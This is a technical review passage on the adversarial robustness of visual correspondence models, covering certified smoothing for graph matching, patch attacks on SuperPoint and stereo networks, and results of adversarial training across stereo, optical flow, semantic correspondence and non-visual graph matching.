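A larger set always gives a larger radius. In the extreme case, the set of all permutations has probability 1 and an unlimited radius, but its certificate is worthless. Comparing CR-OSRS with another method is therefore fair only if both allow the same number of errors.

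CR-OSRS also uses correlated Gaussian noise over the pair of inputs, where standard smoothing perturbs every number independently. For noise with covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the certified region becomes

$$\sqrt{\delta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\delta}<\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

which is an ellipsoid instead of a ball. To see the effect, give the horizontal positions of two keypoints a correlation of 0.8. At the same $p$, the radius grows by 34% for movements in which both keypoints shift together and shrinks by 55% for movements in opposite directions. The area of the region falls by 40%. In exchange, the noise distorts the layout of the keypoints less, so the model should make fewer mistakes and $p$ should rise. Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on the model, which is a good reason to search for the noise distribution, as CR-OSRS does.

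The search has two constraints. First, the noise distribution can't simply adapt to each input, because the proof compares the same noise around the original and perturbed inputs. Second, the noise must treat keypoints consistently when their order changes. Schuchardt and colleagues (2023), in work on tasks with symmetries, give conditions under which smoothing preserves this kind of consistency. Correlations that depend on keypoint locations can satisfy these conditions, but a fixed correlation between "keypoint 3" and "keypoint 7" would not.

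### How large a perturbation can a certificate cover?

Changing every pixel value in a 256×256 image by 8/255 gives a perturbation of length 13.9. With $\sigma=0.5$, which is very heavy noise for pixel values between 0 and 1, a keypoint at 95% has a radius of 0.82. Spread evenly over the image, that is less than half of 1/255 per value. Even with $\sigma=1$ and a million noisy runs that all agree, the radius would be only about 4.4. This kind of smoothing therefore can't confirm or refute the accuracies that Ren and colleagues measured at 8/255. A useful comparison would need attacks limited by total length.

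The gap is easy to overlook when a model is advertised as "certified". Cullen and colleagues warn that users' expectations of "guaranteed" robustness can create security risks, and that practitioners lack clear criteria for evaluating certification schemes.

Keypoint coordinates are a much better target for certification because there are so few of them. With noise of 8 pixels per coordinate in one image, a keypoint whose match still receives 95% of the votes has a certified radius of 13.2 pixels. That covers the 11.3 pixels that the locality attack can move a single keypoint. Moving all ten keypoints as far as the attack allows produces a perturbation with a Euclidean length of 35.8 pixels, well outside the radius. If all 20 coordinates shift equally, the certificate covers about 3 pixels in each.

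To cover pixels and coordinates together, a tester can add noise of size $\sigma_c$ to the colours and $\sigma_z$ to the positions. The certificate then holds for perturbations $\delta_c$ and $\delta_z$ with

$$\frac{\lVert\delta_c\rVert^2}{\sigma_c^2}+\frac{\lVert\delta_z\rVert^2}{\sigma_z^2}<\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)\right)^2$$

so whatever budget the attacker spends on colours is no longer available for moving keypoints. Each noisy run triangulates its own keypoints, which means the guarantee includes every change in the graph that the movements cause. It doesn't cover someone who edits the edges directly. Wang, Jia and colleagues (2020) developed smoothing for that kind of attack on networks that classify nodes or whole graphs, using random changes to the edges. Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*, derive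 a single certificate for joint attacks on continuous and discrete inputs, which could in principle combine altered pixels with altered edges.

It also matters whether the attacker can alter both images. If noise is added to both and the attacker perturbs them equally, the guarantee covers a perturbation to each image of only up to 71% of the certified radius. *Double Down on Defense* (2026) studies a simpler case where a system decides whether a submitted image matches a registered one, and the attacker can alter only the submitted image. The owner can then make an imperceptible change to the registered image in advance to widen the matching margin, which increases the certified radius. A graph matching system that compares every new photograph with one fixed template could try the same approach.

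When a detector supplies the keypoints, a certificate for the matcher covers only part of the system. Luo, Wei and colleagues (2024) work on certificates for the detector in *Certifying Robustness of Learning-Based Keypoint Detection and Pose Estimation Methods*. A proof that no permitted pixel change moves a keypoint by more than 3 pixels could be combined with a matching certificate that covers both the same pixel changes and keypoint shifts of up to 3 pixels.

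No direct successor to CR-OSRS for visual graph matching seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026. Newer smoothing work mostly either widens the range of perturbations, as *Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations* (2026) does, or improves the choice of noise.

### Training with noise

Training for a certificate usually adds random Gaussian noise, without the search or the extra backward passes of adversarial training. Noise alone gave Goodfellow and colleagues' digit classifiers almost no protection, but here the vote provides the protection, and training with noise helps the base model stay accurate on noisy copies so that $p$ is high.

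CR-OSRS combines this kind of data augmentation with a similarity-based regulariser. Its certificates count similar matchings as agreement, so training that makes the noisy matchings more alike can enlarge the certified region even when some keypoints remain wrong.

More noise increases the radius for a given $p$, but it also hides detail, which lowers $p$ and makes the vote less accurate. Schuchardt, Wollschläger and colleagues report that localised noise gives higher accuracy and stronger certificates than earlier methods on image segmentation and node classification. In *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, Sun and colleagues (2026) vary the noise level between inputs and report advantages of 8.6%, 17.1% and 9.1% on ImageNet at radii of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5.

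For keypoints, the loss of accuracy may be modest, since randomly moving them and rebuilding the graph left NGMv2's clean accuracy unchanged. But a certificate depends on accuracy under noise, which Ren and colleagues did not report for that model.

Running a smoothed model is also slow. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) calls the time needed for prediction and certification the method's main weakness. Kumar and Goldstein use 10,000 samples to estimate an output and a million to certify it. At 10 milliseconds per run, a million runs take almost three hours for one pair of images. Adding noise only to the keypoints would be faster, because every run could reuse the same VGG16 features.

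Adversarial training and smoothing can also be combined. In 2019 Salman and colleagues attacked the smoothed classifier during training, which produced larger certified radii than training with noise alone. A similar experiment on graph matching could start from ASAR-GM, though the model would probably need further training on Gaussian noise before its votes were reliable.

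## Does adversarial training work for other correspondence models?

The evidence is limited and mixed. In stereo vision, where a network matches pixels between images from two cameras, adversarial training has helped against small pixel changes, but in a test with patches, two of three networks became unusable. For graphs without images, a thesis mentions a gain but gives little detail. For models that detect their own keypoints or match points between different objects of the same kind, the studies below measure how the models fail but don't test adversarial training.

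### Matchers that detect their own keypoints

SuperPoint is a network that finds keypoints in a photograph and computes a feature vector for each. Pao, Lai and Lin (2024), in *Adversarial Patch for 3D Local Feature Extractor*, attacked it by inserting two patches into images of the same scene. They wanted keypoints on the first patch, seen from one viewpoint, to match keypoints on the second patch, seen from another, so they distorted the second patch in advance to look from the second viewpoint as the first patch did from the first viewpoint.

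They then used the matches to estimate the geometric mapping between the two views, and measured the percentage of image corners it placed within 3 pixels of the right position. This was 51% without patches. With a plain chessboard pattern on the patches, it fell to 39% for patches of size 128 and 13% for size 256. Patches of size 64 had almost no effect.

The chessboard did more damage than the patches Pao and colleagues optimised using SuperPoint's gradient. Those patches left 48% to 51% of corners correct at size 128. SuperPoint divides the image into blocks of 8×8 pixels and predicts whether and where each contains a keypoint, and its pre-training uses synthetic images that resemble chessboards. A chessboard therefore suits the model almost perfectly. The strongest attack at this size started the gradient search from a chessboard and left 33% of corners correct.

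Adversarial training of SuperPoint alone probably couldn't fix this. If two patches look identical, feature vectors computed only from the pixels inside them will be identical too, however the network was trained. The matcher has to use the surroundings to tell the patches apart. SuperGlue and LightGlue can do that with their attention layers, so they might do better than the nearest-neighbour matching in this experiment. Pao and colleagues leave SuperGlue, LightGlue and defences to future work.

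*Black-box Adversarial Attacks on CNN-based SLAM Algorithms* examines a whole camera-tracking system, GCN-SLAM, rather than a detector alone. GCN-SLAM gets its keypoints from a network called GCNv2. The attacker runs FGSM on an ordinary image classifier, without using GCNv2's gradients, and adds the resulting perturbation to every video frame.

At a budget of about 13/255, the system lost track of the camera in 75.7% of the frames of one recording, compared with none before the attack. It lost few or no additional frames in the other four recordings, although in one of them the average position error rose from 0.16 to 0.52 metres. Doubling the budget made the system lose 38.5% of the frames in that recording. It lost no frames at any budget in a recording made around a desk, perhaps because that recording shows many objects and the camera moves little.

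It's hard to tell how much of this damage is adversarial. The experiments don't test random noise of the same size, and a perturbation designed to confuse a classifier may affect a keypoint detector much as noise does. Results for a second system, DXSLAM, are erratic. In one recording, it lost 51.7% of frames without an attack, 15.8% with a perturbation budget of 13/255, and 97.0% at twice that budget.

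Training on noisy frames takes much less compute than adversarial training, so a developer who wanted to harden GCNv2 would need to know whether noise alone is the problem. Protecting the colour images alone wouldn't be enough, because GCN-SLAM also uses a depth camera. When the attack altered the depth images, the system failed to estimate any camera positions.

### Semantic correspondence

Semantic correspondence, like the task of PCA-GM and NGMv2, involves matching the same part on two different objects, such as the left ears of two dogs. But the model can place its answer anywhere in the second image, as with *MARCO*. The answer usually counts as correct if its distance from the true point is at most 10% of the longer side of the object's bounding box.

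Chong (2026), in *Towards Robust Semantic Correspondence*, tested semantic correspondence models under 14 adverse conditions, including rotation, motion blur, JPEG compression, fog and darkness. The benchmark applies each condition to the second image in each of 1,464 pairs from SPair-71k. Unlike adversarial attacks, these corruptions aren't designed to raise a particular model's loss. A model that copes with fog may still fail under a pixel attack too small to see, so the benchmark doesn't measure adversarial robustness.

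Chong used several kinds of data augmentation to train a model based on the image generator Stable Diffusion. This tests whether altered training images help, which is relevant to adversarial training as data augmentation. The last column of the table is for SPair-71k images with natural degradations.

| Augmentation in training | Clean | Average over corruptions | Natural degradations |
|---|---|---|---|
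| None | 77.16% | 58.91% | 62.75% |
| RandAugment | 74.53% | 53.15% | 62.01% |
| AutoAugment | 76.45% | 56.23% | 57.53% |
| AugMix | 77.45% | 58.36% | 61.02% |
| AugMix without geometric changes | 77.00% | 59.16% | 62.13% |
| GeoAug | 78.04% | 59.14% | 62.46% |
| The last two combined in sequence | 78.81% | 60.67% | 64.34% |

The first three methods are general-purpose, and all of them lower accuracy on corrupted images, probably because they can rotate or shift an image without moving its keypoint labels. This is harmless in classification, where a rotated picture of a dog keeps the label "dog", but it makes the labels wrong in keypoint matching. GeoAug moves the labels along with the image.

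The benefits are also mostly limited to changes similar to those used in training. GeoAug raises accuracy under geometric changes from 43.23% to 46.47% but lowers it under blur and noise from 60.97% to 59.48%. AugMix without geometric changes has a slight opposite effect. A model trained with both is more accurate than the unaugmented model on every group of corruptions, by about 1.8 points on average.

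Chong also found that fine-tuning large vision models raises their accuracy on corrupted images but lowers their "relative robustness", measured by how many percentage points of accuracy they lose when images are corrupted. This measure favours models with low accuracy on clean images. DINOv1, an image encoder without fine-tuning, falls from 46.10% to 35.29% and scores better than a combination of Stable Diffusion and DINO that falls from 73.26% to 61.98%. Yet the combination keeps 85% of its clean accuracy, compared with 77% for DINOv1. If fine-tuning does reduce robustness, that would be a concern for adversarial training, which would normally start from a large vision model and fine-tune it.

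When robustness is measured as a share of clean accuracy, fine-tuning seems to do harm only under geometric changes. Stable Diffusion v1.5 keeps 60% of its accuracy under these changes without fine-tuning, while the fine-tuned version in the table, trained without augmentation, keeps 56%. The fine-tuned version does better under blur and noise, at 79% against 75%, and also under digital artefacts and bad weather or lighting. The main check after adversarially fine-tuning a large encoder is therefore probably whether it still handles rotation and changes of viewpoint.

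### Stereo and optical flow

In stereo vision, two cameras side by side photograph the same scene, and a network matches every pixel in the left image to one in the right. The horizontal distance between the two pixels is the disparity $d$, which gives the depth

$$z=\frac{fb}{d}$$

where $f$ is the focal length in pixels and $b$ the distance between the cameras. With $f=640$ and $b=0.54$ metres, a surface 10 metres away has a disparity of 34.6 pixels. An error of 3 pixels in one direction puts it at 10.9 metres.

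In 2021 Wong, Mundhra and Soatto added attacked image pairs to the training data of stereo networks and reported greater robustness without a loss of overall accuracy. Their attack made small pixel changes that differed between the two images. A physical object can't produce such independent changes, because both cameras see the same surface.

Liu, Kuang and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation*, therefore studied patches that look the same to both cameras. Patches they optimised pixel by pixel worked well against the network they were made for but badly against others. Their own attack, PatchHunter, chooses from about 44,000 combinations of simple features such as shape, colour, texture and blur. A reinforcement learning agent tries about 800 of them and judges each one only by the network's output.

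The most damaging patterns tend to be sharp, repeated blocks with many square holes. Repetition gives each pixel several equally good matches. If the blocks in the example above were 15 pixels wide, a match one block off would put the surface at 7 or 17.7 metres instead of 10. The holes also cause errors because the networks rely on neighbouring pixels having similar depths. Across nine networks, the most damaging pattern for each gave between 62% and 90% of the pixels on the patch a wrong disparity, meaning one off by more than 3 pixels and more than 5%.

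#### What happened when Liu and colleagues trained on attacks

Liu and colleagues used PGD for training because PatchHunter would be too slow, needing hundreds of search steps for each batch. At every training step, they ran 20 PGD iterations with a step size of 0.003 to produce a patch aimed at the network's feature matching. They fine-tuned three networks this way on KITTI, a set of street scenes with 200 training pairs, for 6,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.001.

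After adversarial training, PSMNet and RAFT-Stereo became unusable, even on unattacked images. Lower learning rates, such as 0.0001, didn't fix this. The third network, Mocha, still performed well on unattacked images but remained vulnerable to the patterns that PatchHunter had already found. Liu and colleagues show these results as example images, without error rates, and don't explain why PSMNet and RAFT-Stereo failed.

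Their other defence helps narrow down the cause. They fine-tuned the same networks with the same number of steps and the same learning rate, but used random patterns that always had dense holes, repeated blocks and no blur. This table shows the share of wrong pixels:

| Input | PSMNet | RAFT-Stereo | Mocha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning, best pattern for the network | 84.2% | 85.8% | 89.6% |
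| After fine-tuning, no patch | 2.3% | 5.5% | 4.7% |
| After fine-tuning, patterns found earlier | 1.9% | 0.9% | 5.2% |
| After fine-tuning, new patterns | 33.7% | 30.8% | 28.5% |

All three networks survived adversarial training, so the learning rate and the number of steps can't be the whole explanation. If the patches were the usual size, they covered only 9.4% of the image, which left enough of it unaltered to learn from.

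The remaining possible explanation is the PGD examples themselves. The corresponding attack in the same paper lowers the similarity between the left and right features of the same point, instead of directly raising the disparity error. A network could resist this attack by making its features similar everywhere, but then it couldn't use them to tell points apart. Measuring how much the features vary across an image before and after training would test this guess. Another possibility is that the networks needed milder attacks, as NeuroSAT did.

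Mocha's result is easier to explain. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and each PGD step moves them by 0.003, then 20 steps can change a pixel by at most 0.06, or about 15/255. Such small changes can't create the holes, sharp edges and strong contrasts in PatchHunter's patterns. Mocha may well have become more robust to PGD patches, but Liu and colleagues don't report testing this.

The pattern-based defence worked better than suggested by the paper, which describes its generalisation to new patterns as limited. After the fine-tuning, an attacker with access to the new network's outputs could still find patterns outside the training set, such as a chessboard with sparser holes. Even with these patterns, the share of wrong pixels was 60% to 68% lower than before.

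#### Optical flow

More attacks exist for optical flow models, which match pixels between successive video frames, than for stereo models. *RobustSpring* (Oei, Schmalfuss and colleagues, 2025) lists several proposed defences and warns that specialised attacks may overcome them, citing a 2024 study by Scheurer and colleagues. That study tested defences that detect and remove adversarial patches, so it doesn't show that adversarial training fails for optical flow.

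*RobustSpring* is a benchmark of 20 image corruptions, not attacks. All 17 models in its first evaluation were sensitive to them, including nine for optical flow and six for stereo. Oei and colleagues measure how much a model's prediction changes when the image is corrupted, regardless of whether the original prediction was correct, so a model that always gives the same answer counts as perfectly robust. Stability can be misleading after adversarial training too, since PSMNet could have become very stable after its collapse and still been useless.

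### Graphs without images

Graph matching is also used outside vision, for example to find accounts that belong to the same person on two social networks. These graphs have thousands of nodes, and an attacker adds or deletes edges instead of changing pixels or coordinates.

The attack by Zhang and colleagues represents each node by its row in the adjacency matrix, a list of zeros and ones that records which other nodes it is linked to. For a node $v$ in the first graph and its true partner $u$ in the second, the attack raises

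$$\lVert M(v)-u\rVert^2+f(v)+g(u)$$

where $M$ is the learned mapping from the first graph to the second. The first term pushes the partners apart. The functions $f$ and $g$ estimate how many similar nodes surround $v$ and $u$ in their own graphs, so raising them moves both nodes into crowds of lookalikes. PGD then decides which edges to change. It starts from a point that a second learned model selects, because a search from the original graph often fails to reach a wrong matching within the budget.

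The table shows the share of nodes that Fey and colleagues' DGMC model mismatches after different attacks on 5% of the edges. The datasets are two versions of an internet routing network, two social networks, and two years of a co-author network.

| Attack | Routing | Social | Co-authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.7% | 41.6% | 63.2% |
| Random edges | 37.6% | 46.8% | 68.8% |
| PGD attack from earlier work on graph networks | 49.6% | 49.6% | 75.4% |
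| Attack by Zhang and colleagues | 54.9% | 55.7% | 80.7% |

Random changes raise the error rate by 3 to 6 points, and the full attack raises it by 14 to 20. The budget is hard to compare with the one for keypoints, because five percent of the edges is more than 1,500 edges in each routing graph but only about one in a graph of ten keypoints.

#### Adversarial training and a Lipschitz network

The attack also appears in Zhang's (2023) Auburn University thesis, *On the Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning Models on Multi-Graph Scenarios*. According to the abstract, models trained on these perturbations "gained extra robustness". The chapter on the attack gives no figures for this, so the size of the gain and its effect on clean accuracy are unclear.

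The setting also differs from keypoint matching, where a model trains on many image pairs and is then applied to new ones. Here the model has a single pair of graphs, learns from 10% of the known matches and predicts the rest. The attacker changes the graphs before training, so the model learns from damaged data. Adversarial training can add more perturbed copies of the graphs, but it can't restore the original edges.

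Zhang objects that adversarial training offers no guarantee and instead uses a network with a Lipschitz constant of 1, whose output can't change by more than its input does. Each layer's weights have norm $1/K$ and its activation function has a maximum slope of $K$, so their product is 1. The measured constants were between 0.91 and 0.97, compared with 1,260 to 2,880 for unconstrained networks. The constrained network matched more nodes correctly than eight other methods in most tests under attack, but none of the eight used adversarial training.

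The guarantee can't prove that any particular match will survive an attack. Zhang measures the size of a change by the largest change in any single coordinate. Since a node's input consists of zeros and ones, changing one of its edges or all of them counts as a change of 1. Any two nodes in a graph also differ by at most 1, so the bound on how far an attack can move a node is as large as the bound on how far apart two nodes can be. The evidence for the network's robustness is therefore experimental, as it is for adversarial training.

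#### Detecting the attack

*Integrated Defense for Resilient Graph Matching*, by Ren and colleagues (the 2021 team, not the one that developed ASAR-GM), presents a different defense, a model called IDRGM, against two attacks on sets of several graphs. One of these attacks moves nodes into dense groups of similar nodes, as described above, and IDRGM counters it by spreading the nodes of each graph further apart.

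The other attack pushes matching nodes in different graphs as far apart as its budget allows. The most effective arrangement is an equilateral triangle for three graphs and a regular tetrahedron for four. Unrelated nodes rarely form such a regular shape by chance, so IDRGM treats a nearly regular shape within the budget as evidence that the nodes match.

IDRGM's regularity test can't carry over to a pair of images. Two points always form a perfectly regular shape, a line segment, so with two graphs the test accepts every pair of nodes. The only evidence left is the distance between the two nodes, which an ordinary matching model already uses. The part of IDRGM that separates lookalikes doesn't have this limitation.

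### Why some attempts worked and others did not

The studies differ most clearly in how closely the training examples resembled the test attack. Wong and colleagues trained and tested on small pixel changes, and the Auburn thesis trained on perturbations from its own attack. Liu and colleagues trained Mocha on small pixel changes and tested it on bold patterns with holes. When they trained it on the patterns instead, known patterns became almost harmless and new ones kept about a third of their effect. PCA-GM behaved similarly when it was trained on altered pixels and tested on moved keypoints.

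Following the gradient may also be a poor way to find patches to train on. A chessboard used against SuperPoint and PatchHunter's patterns used against stereo networks both did at least as much damage as most patches made with gradient steps alone, so PGD evidently stops well short of the worst permitted input in these cases. Training on a varied set of hand-designed patterns takes less compute and covers more of what an attacker might print. For changes of 8/255 spread over a whole image, no simple pattern is known to do better than the gradient, so PGD remains the natural choice.

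The stereo networks were also at a disadvantage because they had already finished training. Fine-tuning on 200 image pairs had to make them robust without erasing what they had learned from other data. Ren and colleagues, by contrast, used NGMv2's official settings, which suggests that they attacked their models throughout a full training run. A fair comparison would train PSMNet with attacks from the start, or gradually raise the strength of the attacks and the share of images attacked.

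Keypoint matching may be an easier problem to defend. A graph matching model chooses among 6 to 23 candidates, usually several pixels apart, and the one-to-one rule corrects some of its mistakes. A stereo network has no such rule and typically chooses among up to 192 disparities for every pixel, many of them nearly identical. A semantic correspondence model can place its answer anywhere in the image. With more candidates, a wrong one is more likely to score almost as well as the right one, so a smaller perturbation is enough to change the answer. LightGlue would be an informative next test because its hundreds or thousands of keypoints put it between the two extremes.
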